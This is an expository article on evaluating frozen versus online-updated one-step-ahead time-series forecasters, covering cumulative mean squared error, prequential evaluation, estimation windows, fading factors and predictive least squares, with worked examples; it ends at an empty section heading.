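# Comparing one-step-ahead forecasters that are frozen or updated: cumulative error scores and their limits

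## One-step-ahead forecasts from frozen and updated models

A time series is a quantity recorded in time order, such as hourly temperature or daily share price, and forecasting it means predicting later values from earlier ones. Statisticians and econometricians studied forecasting for decades before machine learning researchers took it up in large numbers. Researchers in these fields still disagree about how to judge forecasts. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, found no generally accepted standard that covers every situation.

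In one of the simplest tests, a forecaster predicts the next value in a series, receives the true value, then predicts the one after it, and so on to the end. The test works for frozen models, whose parameters are estimated beforehand and stay fixed, and for updated models, whose parameters keep changing as values arrive. Researchers often compare the two by their cumulative mean squared error (CumMSE), which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the number of steps. What a difference in CumMSE means depends on what each model does with the values it receives, and this can vary in more ways than whether the parameters are updated.

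### The set-up, with a small example

Let y(t) be the value of the series at time t. The forecast origin is the last time whose value the forecaster knows, and the horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the time being forecast. A one-step-ahead forecast has a horizon of one, so it predicts y(t) from information up to time t−1. Its error is the true value minus the prediction. Squared loss is the square of that error, so an error of 2 has four times the loss of an error of 1. The analyst estimates the model on the earlier (training) part of the series and scores forecasts on the later (test) part.

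An autoregression predicts a series from its own past. The smallest one is

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + noise,

with a single parameter, a. Suppose the training values are 2, 2, 0 and 4. Least squares, the usual method, picks the a that makes the squared errors on the training data as small as possible, which works out as

a = Σ y(t−1)·y(t) / Σ y(t−1)².

The three steps in the training data are from 2 to 2, 2 to 0, and 0 to 4. The numerator is 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 and the denominator is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, so a is 0.5. The forecast for the fifth value is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The actual value is 3, so the error is 1 and the squared loss is 1.

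Any such model needs to be compared with a simple baseline. The standard choice is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value; here it would have been 4. If a series is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus fresh noise, the naive forecast is the best one possible. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series and got a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.96 for the naive forecast, against 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. Complicated models can also do worse than the naive forecast on series that do have a pattern. Aydin and Kozat (2022), in *A Hybrid Framework for Sequential Data Prediction with End-to-End Optimization*, plotted one hourly series on which an LSTM, a neural network with a running memory, mostly repeated the last value. The LSTM's average error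 was 7.2%, against 4.2% for the naive forecast.

### Five uses of a new value

Back to the example. The value 3 has arrived, and the next task is to forecast y(6).

The forecaster can discard the 3 and keep forecasting from the old origin. It then uses its earlier forecast of 2 in place of the 3, so the new forecast is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This is a two-step forecast, and the horizon grows by one with each further value it discards.

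It can take the 3 as an input and leave a alone. The forecast is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

A frozen model can update a hidden state. Suppose the recorded numbers are noisy readings of an underlying level that follows the autoregression. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for this, predicts the level and then moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading. The size of the move depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the reading. If the two are equally uncertain, the estimate moves halfway. With a predicted level of 2 and a reading of 3, the new estimate is 2.5 and the forecast is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The parameter a is still 0.5. A recurrent neural network with fixed weights works in a similar way, changing its memory with each input.

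The updated model can adjust its parameter a with a gradient step, which subtracts the slope of the loss times a small learning rate. The loss on the last forecast was (3 − 4a)², and its slope at a = 0.5 is −8. With a learning rate of 0.01, a rises to 0.58 and the next forecast is 0.58 × 3 = 1.74.

The forecaster can also refit from scratch with the new value included. The step from 4 to 3 adds 12 to the numerator of a and 16 to its denominator, so a becomes 16/24, or about 0.67, and the forecast is 2.

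| Use of the value 3 | a afterwards | Forecast of y(6) | Regime | Squared error if y(6) = 2 | Squared error if y(6) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0.50 | 1.00 | offline | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Input only | 0.50 | 1.50 | offline | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Update a hidden state | 0.50 | 1.25 | offline | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Small parameter step | 0.58 | 1.74 | online | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Full refit | 0.67 | 2.00 | online | 0.00 | 1.00 |

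The ranking at y(6) = 2 is the reverse of the ranking at y(6) = 1. A single outcome is almost no evidence of which use is better, so people accumulate errors over many steps.

In the regime column, a model is offline if its parameters stay fixed during the test, regardless of changes to its inputs or hidden state, and online if its parameters change. Of the three offline uses, only discarding new values does not give one-step forecasts.

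### Where papers draw the line

Published work does not always follow this rule, and the same word can mean different things. Aydin and Kozat covered three of the five uses in one paper. On four regression datasets, several of their models learned online by gradient steps. On series from the M4 competition, a public contest with 100,000 series, they forecast the test part one step at a time without refitting. This is the input-only use, which they called offline. Then they forecast 48 hours ahead from one origin, as the contest had required, by feeding the model its own predictions in place of true values. Elsewhere in the paper, "frozen" describes a part of the network that they held fixed during training, not a whole model frozen for the test.

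Models in an "online" comparison can be updated unevenly. In a follow-up, *Hybrid State Space-based Learning for Sequential Data Prediction with Joint Optimization*, Aydin, Fazla and Kozat (2023) counted only three of their five baselines as suited to online learning: the naive forecast, a small feed-forward network and an LSTM. The naive forecast has no parameters to learn. They refitted LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, after every 50 new observations because refitting at every step took too long. LightGBM therefore made 50 forecasts in a row from the same trees. For SARIMAX, a linear model that handles seasonality and outside variables, they used its Kalman filter "to perform training".

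Updating a filter's state is an offline operation if the state holds only an estimated level, but an online one if it holds the model's coefficients. In the usual formulations of SARIMAX, the coefficients are not part of the state, and estimating them takes many passes over the whole series. Aydin and colleagues rewrote the model to include the coefficients in the state, so that a single pass revises them along with everything else.

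Preprocessing can also make it unclear whether a forecaster is frozen or updated. Both papers standardise the data by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In the offline tests, the mean and standard deviation come from the training part, while in the online tests they are running figures that change with each observation. A network with fixed weights and a running mean would be only partly frozen.

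The most awkward clash in terminology is over the word "update". In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain it, Tashman (2000) uses "update" to mean feeding a model new data as inputs and "recalibrate" to mean refitting it. A model that is "updated" in Tashman's sense is therefore frozen in the offline regime. Forecasters usually refit classical models such as ARIMA at every new origin, and a widely used software package does so by default, but they mostly give machine learning models new inputs and refit them only occasionally. Someone who compares the two types of model with default settings may therefore be comparing refitting policies unintentionally.

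### Test-then-train

The procedure that lets frozen and updated models share one test is a loop. Data-stream researchers, who study models that learn from data arriving without end, call it test-then-train:

1. Forecast y(t) from the values up to time t−1.
2. Reveal the true value y(t).
3. Score the forecast and add the loss to the running total.
4. Update the model with y(t), move on by one step, and go back to 1.

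A frozen model goes through the same loop, but step 4 only keeps y(t) as an input for the next forecast. An updated model must forecast each value before refitting on it. If the refit in the example came before the forecast of the fifth value, a would already be 0.67, the forecast would be 2.67, and the squared loss would drop from 1 to 0.11 because the model had already trained on that value.

This procedure is also commonly called prequential evaluation, a name from the statistician Philip Dawid that joins "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid (1984) set out the approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, published in the Royal Statistical Society's journal. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Dawid proposed turning each candidate model into a strategy for predicting the next outcome from the outcomes so far, then choosing the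 model whose strategy has the smallest accumulated prediction error. Hjorth (1982), under the name forward validation, and Rissanen (1984) had related ideas. Ranking models by CumMSE applies Dawid's rule with squared loss.

Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, give the loop almost exactly as above, with the rule "No peeping". His standard example of a forecasting system is a statistical model that the forecaster fully refits after every observation. The score of such a system measures a learning procedure, including how much data it needs before it forecasts well, whereas the score of a frozen model measures one fitted equation. Both are legitimate things to measure, but CumMSE looks the same in either case.

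Dawid intended the score to ignore how the forecasts were produced. Fifteen years after the original paper, Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* stated the weak prequential principle, which says that a verdict on a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. A weather forecaster with no explicit model can therefore be tested on equal terms with a neural network. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called it "a rather vague principle" and said that he was as confused about it as when he introduced it. When scores follow this principle, nobody can recover from them how a model used the data, so an analyst comparing frozen and updated models has to record that separately.

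The loop also differs from cross-validation, the usual method in machine learning, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part from the others. Neither method uses an observation to predict itself, but under cross-validation two observations can each help predict the other. The abstract of the NeurIPS tutorial *Prequential Analysis* gives this as a reason to prefer one-step forecasts made in sequence.

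### Fixed, expanding and rolling estimation

Step 4 does not specify which data a refit should use. Econometricians settled on three schemes, which West and McCracken (1995) define exactly in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*. Let R be the number of observations available at the first forecast and t the number available now.

- Fixed: estimate once, on observations 1 to R, and keep the result for every forecast.
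- Recursive: estimate on observations 1 to t, so that the sample grows. The more common name today is an expanding window.
- Rolling: estimate on the latest R observations, t−R+1 to t, and drop an old one whenever a new one comes in.

In the example, R is 4. After the value 3 arrives, the fixed scheme gives a = 0.5 and a forecast of 1.5. The expanding window gives a = 0.67 and a forecast of 2. The rolling window drops the first value, 2, and keeps 2, 0, 4 and 3, so a is 12/20 = 0.6 and the forecast is 1.8. West and McCracken point out that later data still enter the forecasts under the fixed scheme, so it corresponds to the input-only use in the table above.

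The choice of window depends on the series and the model. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, where every observation matters. They expect little difference between expanding and rolling windows for exponential smoothing, which puts almost no weight on the distant past. A rolling window may help autoregressive machine learning models, which cannot otherwise distinguish old data from new.

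A rolling window is easy to confuse with a rolling origin. Tashman contrasts a fixed origin, which gives one split and one set of forecasts, with a rolling origin, which moves forward through the test part and gives a new forecast at each position. He preferred rolling origins because a single origin may fall in an unusual stretch, and a forecaster's score should not depend on one phase of the business cycle. In a one-step test that uses new values, the origin always rolls, even for a frozen model. Whether the estimation window also rolls is a separate decision.

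Some tests also work in blocks. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes a version that trains the model on the first block of data, tests it on the next, adds that block to the training data, and repeats until no blocks remain. The model stays frozen while it forecasts each block and is refitted before the next.

### Concept drift

Old data are worth dropping if the series no longer behaves as it used to. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between past and future values. If a moves from 0.5 to 0.9 halfway through the test, a frozen model keeps using 0.5, and an expanding window mixes data from before and after the change. A rolling window contains only data from after the change once R new observations have arrived.

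Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) define drift more widely in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Real drift is a change in the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, and virtual drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. Virtual drift alone can worsen a frozen model's forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues show a random-walk-like series that climbs above the range of its training data. The rule that produces each value from the last never changes, but machine learning models trained on the raw values cannot follow the series upwards, and their forecasts are much worse in the later part of the test.

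Data-stream researchers adopted the prequential loop mainly because of drift. A stream may have no end and its distribution may shift, so a score from one fixed split describes the model at only one moment. Their aim differs slightly from a forecaster's. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, stream researchers evaluate models as observations arrive, with no sample size fixed in advance, whereas forecasters have a finite dataset and want to estimate the loss on the values that will follow it.

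Scoring every step puts models that learn during the test at a disadvantage. Haug and colleagues note that the running score includes forecasts from the burn-in, the early period when forecasts are often poor because the model has barely begun training. Their remedies are to score only a recent window of forecasts or to give older errors less weight. A model trained in advance and then frozen has no burn-in in its score because it made its early errors on the training data, and the score does not include those errors.

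## How the cumulative mean squared error is computed and read

How long a burn-in weighs on an updated model's score follows from the arithmetic of CumMSE. Let e(s) be the forecast error at step s of the test. Aydin and colleagues define the score at step t as

CumMSE(t) = [e(1)² + e(2)² + … + e(t)²] / t.

The cumulative mean squared error is a mean squared error over an ever-expanding window. The window holds forecast errors rather than training data, so it expands for a frozen model too. Data-stream researchers use the same formula with other losses and call the result the prequential error. *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) defines it this way, and *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025), which presents a learning method for drifting streams, uses the same definition as common practice in the field.

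### Computing the score step by step

A program can keep the score up to date without storing past errors. Write M(t) for CumMSE(t). The sum of squared errors up to step t is t·M(t). It is also the sum up to the previous step, (t−1)·M(t−1), plus the newest squared error. Setting the two equal and dividing by t gives

M(t) = M(t−1) + [e(t)² − M(t−1)] / t.

Squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 0 produce scores of 4, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. At the third step, the new squared error of 1 is 1.5 below the old mean of 2.5, so the score falls by a third of that difference, to 2.

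The curve rises when the newest squared error is above the running mean and falls when it is below, but the same difference moves the curve less at later steps. A squared error that exceeds the mean by 5 lifts the curve by 0.5 at step 10 and by 0.005 at step 1,000.

The same arithmetic lets a reader recover recent performance from a printed curve. The mean squared error over the steps after r, up to t, is

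[t·M(t) − r·M(r)] / (t − r).

If the cumulative mean squared error is 3.0 at step 100 and 1.02 at step 1,000, the mean squared error over steps 101 to 1,000 is (1,020 − 300)/900 = 0.8.

Aydin and colleagues say they divide by t to get smoother curves that show the mean performance. Without the division, the score would be a running total that can never fall. The score is still in squared units after the division, so quoting prices in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 10,000. This does not affect the ranking of models on one series, since all their scores change by the same factor. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, divided hourly bicycle rental counts by 2,000 before scoring. Their algorithm's mean squared error of 0.00134 on that scale corresponds to a root mean squared error of 73 rentals an hour.

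The last point of the curve, which Aydin and colleagues report in their results table, is the ordinary mean squared error over the whole stream. Because this value does not depend on the order of the errors, a model that starts badly and improves can end with the same score as one that starts well and deteriorates.

### How far the curve lags

Suppose forecaster A has a squared error of 1.0 at every step. Forecaster B learns during the test, and its squared error is 3.0 in a burn-in of 100 steps and 0.8 afterwards. B is the better forecaster from step 101. After step 100, its CumMSE is

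[3.0 × 100 + 0.8 × (t − 100)] / t = 0.8 + 220/t.

| Step | B's squared error at that step | B's CumMSE | A's CumMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The curves cross at step 1,100, a thousand steps after B became better. During its 100-step burn-in, B accumulated 200 more squared error than A (2.0 per step), and afterwards its squared error was only 0.2 per step lower than A's. In general, if B's squared error is d per step higher than A's during a burn-in of n steps and g per step lower afterwards, the curves cross at step n(1 + d/g). If g were 0.1 instead of 0.2, they would cross at step 2,100.

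A test that stopped at step 1,000 would rank A first, because A had the smaller total loss over the whole test. A would still be the wrong choice to forecast step 1,001.

Because of this lag, CumMSE also understates the current error of a model that gets worse. Suppose a frozen model has a squared error of 1.0 until concept drift doubles it to 2.0 after step 5,000, while an updated model stays at 1.2 throughout. The updated model is better from step 5,001, but the frozen model's CumMSE is only 1.09 at step 5,500 and does not reach the updated model's 1.2 until step 6,250.

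On stationary data, where the process generating the series does not change, the lag eventually disappears. Gama and colleagues proved that if a learner's error rate approaches the lowest achievable rate as data accumulate, its running mean error converges to that same rate, though this can take a long time. They calculated that a running error rate needs 18,444 observations to be within one percentage point of its expected value with 95% probability. This figure applies to losses between 0 and 1. Squared errors have no upper limit, so the number needed for CumMSE depends on how variable the errors are.

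### Two versions of the Alcoa curves

Aydin and Kozat plotted CumMSE curves for daily forecasts of the share price of Alcoa, an aluminium producer, from 2000 to 2020. A year later, Aydin and colleagues repeated the test with a new hybrid model. In both papers, the models learned online from the previous five prices, and the researchers used the first 10% of the series to choose the models' settings. Both papers also included the same two ordinary networks, an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which is similar but has fewer internal parts.

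The GRU started with a much larger error than the LSTM in both papers. In the 2022 curves, its error matched the LSTM's after about 3,000 data points but never became lower. In the 2023 curves, its error matched the LSTM's after about 2,000 points and was lower from then on.

A narrowing gap is weak evidence that the GRU had become the better forecaster. The gap between two CumMSE curves is the difference between the models' total squared errors divided by t, so it shrinks even if the models are equally accurate from some point on. If one model's total squared error is 200 higher after 100 steps and the two models' errors match afterwards, the gap is 2.0 at step 100, 0.2 at step 1,000 and 0.07 at step 3,000. The 2022 curves could therefore come from a GRU that became as accurate as the LSTM early on but never more accurate.

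The crossing in the 2023 curves is stronger evidence. The totals are equal where the curves cross, so the GRU must have made up its early deficit with smaller squared errors somewhere in the first 2,000 points, about eight years of trading. For part of that time it was the better forecaster even though its curve was still higher. After the crossing, its lower curve shows only that its total stayed lower. The LSTM could have been more accurate for long stretches without the curves crossing again.

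The two papers disagree about the final order of the GRU and the LSTM on the same series, although the networks are nominally the same in both. Different tuned settings or random starting weights could explain this. Either way, the order is not a secure result.

Both papers also point to the financial crisis of late 2008, which falls at around 2,000 data points in one and 2,200 in the other. Aydin and colleagues report that the CumMSE of the ordinary networks rose noticeably there, while that of the hybrids did not. A visible rise so late in a curve requires very large errors. For the mean to rise by 10% over the 50 steps after step 2,200, a model's squared error in those steps must average 5.5 times its earlier mean. The hybrids' flat curves are weaker evidence, because doubling a hybrid's squared error for 50 steps would have raised its curve by only about 2%.

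### Leaving out the first errors

The simplest remedy for the burn-in is to start scoring later. With the first b errors left out, the score becomes

[e(b+1)² + … + e(t)²] / (t − b).

With b = 100 in the example, B is ahead from its first scored step. With b = 50, the score still includes half of the burn-in, and the curves cross at step 600. Each additional burn-in step left out of the score makes the crossing come ten steps earlier, so the result can depend heavily on the analyst's choice of b. It is safer to fix b before seeing any scores and use the same value for every model.

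In *Forecast evaluation*, a guide to a forecasting package for the R language, Bacher (2023) forecasts the heat demand of a building with a model that revises its coefficients every hour. Demand is close to 5.9 kilowatts at the start, but the first one-hour-ahead forecasts include 10.5 and 2.9, and one three-hour-ahead forecast reaches 29.4. Bacher leaves the first week, 168 of the 1,824 hours, out of the score. Bacher also warns that models must be compared on exactly the same points. Some hours of data are missing, and the naive forecast has nothing to repeat after a missing value, so Bacher scores only the hours for which every model has a forecast.

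Other researchers leave a fixed share of the series unscored. Zhdanov and Kalnishkan (2010), in *Linear Probability Forecasting*, scored only the last two thirds of each series to avoid starting effects, to choose settings on the first third, and to compare their online algorithms with a model trained once on that third and then frozen. Noarov and Roth used the first 10% of each of their three regression streams as a common unscored stretch, which left between 15,642 and 36,518 scored steps. For their four streams with yes-or-no outcomes, they plotted the average loss from the start.

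Leaving the burn-in out of the score hides the errors the model makes while it is starting up. Someone who has to forecast a new series with no history will face those errors, so the score makes the learning model look better than it will be for them. It also removes only the first burn-in. If the series changes at step 5,000 and the model has to learn again, the new errors still enter the average.

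### Sliding windows and fading factors

The two remedies that Haug and colleagues recommend act throughout the test, not only at its start. A sliding window averages only the latest w squared errors:

M_w(t) = [e(t−w+1)² + … + e(t)²] / w.

At each step the newest squared error enters the window and the oldest one leaves, so the program has to store the last w squared errors. B's score drops below A's at step 191 with w = 100 and at step 555 with w = 500.

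A shorter window reacts faster but gives a noisier curve. If forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of a squared error is about 1.4 times its mean. An average of 100 of them then has a standard deviation of about 14% of the mean, so A's curve would fluctuate by about 0.14 around 1.0, which is most of B's true lead of 0.2. With w = 1,000 the fluctuation shrinks to about 0.04, but B's score does not drop below A's until step 1,010.

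Choosing w in advance is hard for squared errors. *Online Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Operator Performance* (2016) contrasts regression with classification, where each forecast is right or wrong and researchers can assume a reasonable variance for the error. In regression, the variance of the error depends on the variance of the series, which may change with concept drift.

A windowed score also shifts abruptly when an old burst of errors leaves the window, as Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. If A had a single squared error of 50 at step 400, its 100-step score would jump by about 0.5 at that step and fall by the same amount at step 500, even though A's forecasts had not improved.

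A fading factor avoids this drop by reducing the weight of old errors gradually. It is a number α slightly below 1, and the program multiplies the weight of every past error by α at each step. Gama and colleagues keep two running quantities:

S(t) = e(t)² + α·S(t−1) and N(t) = 1 + α·N(t−1),

both starting from zero, and the score is S(t)/N(t). S is the faded sum of squared errors and N is the sum of their weights, which approaches 1/(1−α). The program needs to store only these two numbers. With α = 1 the score is CumMSE again.

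In the example, let k be the number of steps since the burn-in ended. For α = 0.99, the burn-in's share of the total weight is

0.99^k × (1 − 0.99^100) / (1 − 0.99^(100+k)).

B's score is 0.8 plus 2.2 times this share, so the two scores are equal when the share is 1/11. That happens after a little more than 198 steps, and B has the lower score from step 299.

Dividing by N matters early in the test. A common shortcut skips this division and updates the score as α times the old score plus (1−α) times the new squared error, starting from zero. After t steps the weights add up to only 1 − α^t. For α = 0.99 this sum is about 0.10 after ten steps, so a forecaster with a constant squared error of 1.0 would score about 0.10. Prati and de Faria use ratios, in which the missing weight cancels, but it does not cancel in a mean squared error.

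They also give two figures for comparing a fading factor with a window. The memory horizon, 1/(1−α), is 100 steps for α = 0.99. The effective sample size, (1+α)/(1−α), determines how noisy the score is, and is 199 for the same α. With a window of 199 steps, which would be about as noisy, B would pull ahead at step 281, so the two methods perform much alike in this example. *Online Learning With Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments* (2020) uses α = 0.99, whereas Gama and colleagues give 0.999 as an example of a suitable value.

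| Score | Setting | Step by which B is level or ahead | Errors averaged (effective number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CumMSE | none | 1,100 | all |
| Burn-in left out | first 50 steps | 600 | all but 50 |
| Burn-in left out | first 100 steps | 101 | all but 100 |
| Sliding window | 100 steps | 191 | 100 |
| Sliding window | 500 steps | 555 | 500 |
| Fading factor | 0.99 | 299 | 199 |
| Fading factor | 0.999 | 769 | 1,999 |

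Windows and fading factors hide rare failures. For example, suppose forecaster C has a squared error of 0.8 except in a burst of 20 steps in every 1,000, when it is 21. Its long-run mean is 1.2, which is worse than A's. A 100-step window contains part of a burst for only 119 steps in every 1,000, so C would rank ahead of A for the other 881. CumMSE ranks the two correctly in the long run. Reporting only a windowed score in a results table is also risky, because its final value describes only the last w steps.

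It therefore makes sense to plot both the cumulative average loss and the average over recent rounds. Noarov and Roth plot the cumulative average for their real streams and, for two versions of their algorithm, the average loss over the latest 1,000 rounds. The version designed to adapt faster to changes lowered the average loss over a whole stream of electricity price movements from 0.077 to 0.064, and the 1,000-round curves show that much of the gain came in the later stretches, where losses were high. On a stream about whether an office was occupied, the faster version was better overall but not in every stretch.

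### Averaging the running averages

Zhdanov and Kalnishkan proposed a score that moves in the opposite direction and gives early errors more weight. They compute the running mean at every step of the test and then average all of these running means. For a test of T steps, the average of running mean squared errors (AMSE) is

AMSE = [M(1) + M(2) + … + M(T)] / T.

The squared error at step s enters M(s) and every later running mean, divided each time by the number of steps so far. Its total weight in AMSE is therefore

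(1/s + 1/(s+1) + … + 1/T) / T ≈ ln(T/s) / T.

The ordinary mean squared error gives every step a weight of 1/T. AMSE gives more weight than that to steps in roughly the first 37% of the test and less to later steps. The first tenth of the test carries about 33% of the total weight and the last tenth about 0.5%. In the example with A and B, the AMSE ranking does not change until about step 5,500, compared with step 1,100 for CumMSE.

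The final mean squared error weights every test error equally and ignores their order. Zhdanov and Kalnishkan were therefore not quite right to justify AMSE by saying that the final value reflects an algorithm's quality only at the very end of the process. AMSE does depend on the order, but only by favouring models that do well early. It suits a user who may stop at any step, with all steps equally likely, and who cares about the mean loss up to that point.

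The choice changed a ranking in their experiments. The task was to forecast whether the next value of a series would rise, fall or stay within a narrow band around the current value. Each forecast gave a probability to each class. The researchers scored it by Brier loss, the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the other two. On C4, a transport series, they compared an online logistic regression, refitted at every step, with a simple forecaster that averaged the last ten outcomes.

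| Series C4 | Mean loss (MSE) | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Online logistic regression | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Average of the last ten outcomes | 0.690 | 0.698 |

The logistic regression had a better mean loss but a worse AMSE, so its errors were concentrated early in the test, even though the test began only after the first third of the series. Across the five methods and six series, the two measures gave a different order in only one other case, between two nearly identical algorithms on series C9, where the differences were 0.001 or less.

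Neither forecaster did well, which makes the reversal on C4 less important. Giving each class a probability of one third always produces a Brier loss of 0.667, which is lower than all four losses in the table.

Comparing a single model's AMSE with its ordinary mean loss is more informative. If the AMSE is higher, the model's errors were mostly larger early in the test, and if it is lower, they were mostly larger late. On C9, the online logistic regression had a mean loss of 0.712 and an AMSE of 0.756, so it improved during the test. The frozen version, with parameters estimated on the first third of the series, had a mean loss of 0.977 and an AMSE of 0.917, so it got worse.

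## What updating gains and costs in theory

A frozen model can fall behind an updated one, as on series C9, because its parameters were estimated from limited data and so are slightly wrong from the start, or because the series changes after training. Simple formulas approximate the size of both effects for linear models such as autoregressions, which forecast by multiplying each input by a parameter and adding the results.

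### The learning cost in a stable series

Suppose a series follows a linear model with k parameters that never change, plus independent noise with variance s². A forecaster who knew the parameters would still have a mean squared error of s², because nobody can forecast the noise. A forecaster who has to estimate them has a larger error, and the difference is the estimation error.

The simplest case is a series that fluctuates around a constant level. The level is the only parameter, and its least-squares estimate is the average of the m training values. This average has a variance of s²/m, so the mean squared forecast error is s² + s²/m. With k parameters the learning cost is roughly k times as large:

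learning cost per forecast ≈ k·s²/m.

Rissanen, Roos and Myllymäki, in *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*, give a more exact version for inputs that do not depend on the noise. If the forecaster refits at every step, its expected squared error at step t is s²·(1 + c(t)), where c(t) depends only on the inputs. The term c(t) is larger when the new inputs are unusual compared with earlier ones, and it averages about k/t when the inputs are stable.

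A model frozen after m observations therefore has an extra error of about k·s²/m at every test step, while a refitted model's extra error shrinks as k·s²/t. With k = 10, s² = 1 and a series of 1,000 values, the first 100 of them for training, the frozen model's extra error stays at 0.10. The refitted model's extra error falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The sum of 10/t over the 900 test steps is about 10 × ln(1,000/100) = 23, or 0.026 per step. The expected CumMSE at the end is 1.10 for the frozen model and 1.026 for the refitted one.

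The gain from refitting depends mostly on the amount of training data. The table uses k = 10, s² = 1 and 900 test steps throughout.

| Training values | Extra error per step, frozen | Extra error per step, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
| 300 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These are averages over many possible training samples. The extra error of a single frozen model has a standard deviation of about s²·√(2k)/m, which is 0.045 in the first row, so values of 0.06 and 0.14 would both be unremarkable. A frozen model keeps the extra error set by its training sample for the whole test.

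The formula underestimates the learning cost when m is not much larger than k. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the exact value is k·s²/(m−k−1). With 100 training values, this gives 0.112 instead of 0.100, and with 20 it gives 1.11 instead of 0.50.

Models with a time trend are another exception. Chi, Ing and Yu (2020), in *Negative Moment Bounds for Stochastic Regression Models with Deterministic Trends*, proved that a polynomial trend with p terms adds an error of about p²·s²/m instead of p·s²/m. A straight line has two terms but adds as much error as four ordinary parameters, because the next value lies just beyond the end of the data, where a fitted line is least certain. Seasonal terms (sines and cosines) add the usual amount. In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, the errors were close to these formulas with as few as 100 observations.

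Refitting also cannot correct a model of the wrong form. *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series* (Ing, 2007) studies autoregressions with k lags on series that may depend on their entire past. The extra error is then the sum of the error from estimating the k parameters and a misfit that would remain even with their best possible values. More data reduce the estimation error but not the misfit. If the misfit is 0.2, the two scores above become 1.30 and 1.226, and the difference between them does not change.

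### Choosing models by accumulated error

If the forecaster refits from the beginning of the series, the excess squared errors from estimation, k·s²/t at step t, add up to about k·s²·ln(T) after T steps. Wei (1987), in *Adaptive Prediction by Least Squares Predictors in Stochastic Regression Models*, analysed this accumulated excess for general linear models, including autoregressions of unstable series.

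In *A Predictive Least-Squares Principle* (1986), Rissanen had already proposed choosing between models by their accumulated squared one-step errors. This method, predictive least squares, is Dawid's rule with squared loss, applied to linear models that the forecaster refits at every step. It needs no separate penalty for complexity, because a model with more parameters makes larger errors while it is learning. With s² = 1 and T = 1,000, learning adds about 14 to the total squared error of a model with 2 parameters and 69 to that of a model with 10. The larger model has the lower total only if its better fit removes more than 55.

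Predictive least squares is closely related to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models after fitting each one once to all n values:

BIC = (n/2)·ln(σ̂²) + ((k+1)/2)·ln(n).

Here σ̂² is the mean squared error of the fitted model on the data used to fit it, and the extra 1 counts the noise variance as a parameter. Smaller values are better. The link takes one line of algebra. For a model refitted at every step, CumMSE is roughly σ̂² + k·s²·ln(n)/n. Since σ̂² is close to s² and the second term is small, taking logarithms and multiplying by n/2 gives

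(n/2)·ln(CumMSE) ≈ (n/2)·ln(σ̂²) + (k/2)·ln(n).

This is BIC, apart from a term that is the same for every model. CumMSE and BIC therefore rank refitted linear models in nearly the same order when the sample is large and the series is stable. Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, split the accumulated error into a fit term and a complexity penalty and studied when the two criteria agree. He also proposed a replacement for predictive least squares that avoids some of its small-sample problems.

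Most of the penalty for complexity comes from the early errors, so leaving out the burn-in makes it easier for large models to win. If scoring starts at step m, each parameter adds only s²·ln(T/m) to the total, which is 2.3s² instead of 6.9s² for m = 100 and T = 1,000. Ing worked out the equivalent penalty in a formula like BIC. For 1,000 values, leaving out the first tenth corresponds to a penalty of about 3.6 per parameter, compared with 6.9 for BIC and 2 for AIC, a more lenient criterion.

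Ing found that the accuracy of the chosen model can vary greatly with where the cumulative error score starts. Starting late works well when the series is more complicated than every candidate, as is common in practice. If one of the small candidates is correct, starting late sometimes leads to choosing a model that is too large.

Freezing also changes the penalty for each parameter. With 100 training values and 900 test steps, each parameter adds 9·s² to a frozen model's total error and 2.3·s² to a refitted model's, so the best number of parameters can differ between the two. Speed and Yu's *Model Selection and Prediction* treats prediction with and without refitting as separate problems, each with its own lower bound on the error.

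The lower bound for refitting comes from Rissanen (1986), who proved in *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling* a limit on how briefly anyone can encode a series, which also limits how well anyone can forecast it. Rissanen and colleagues explain that no method can beat this limit on average except for a negligible set of parameter values. For a linear model with normal noise, the limit corresponds to an accumulated excess of about k·s²·ln(T). Refitted least squares is therefore close to the best possible without information from outside the series.

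### When a parameter drifts

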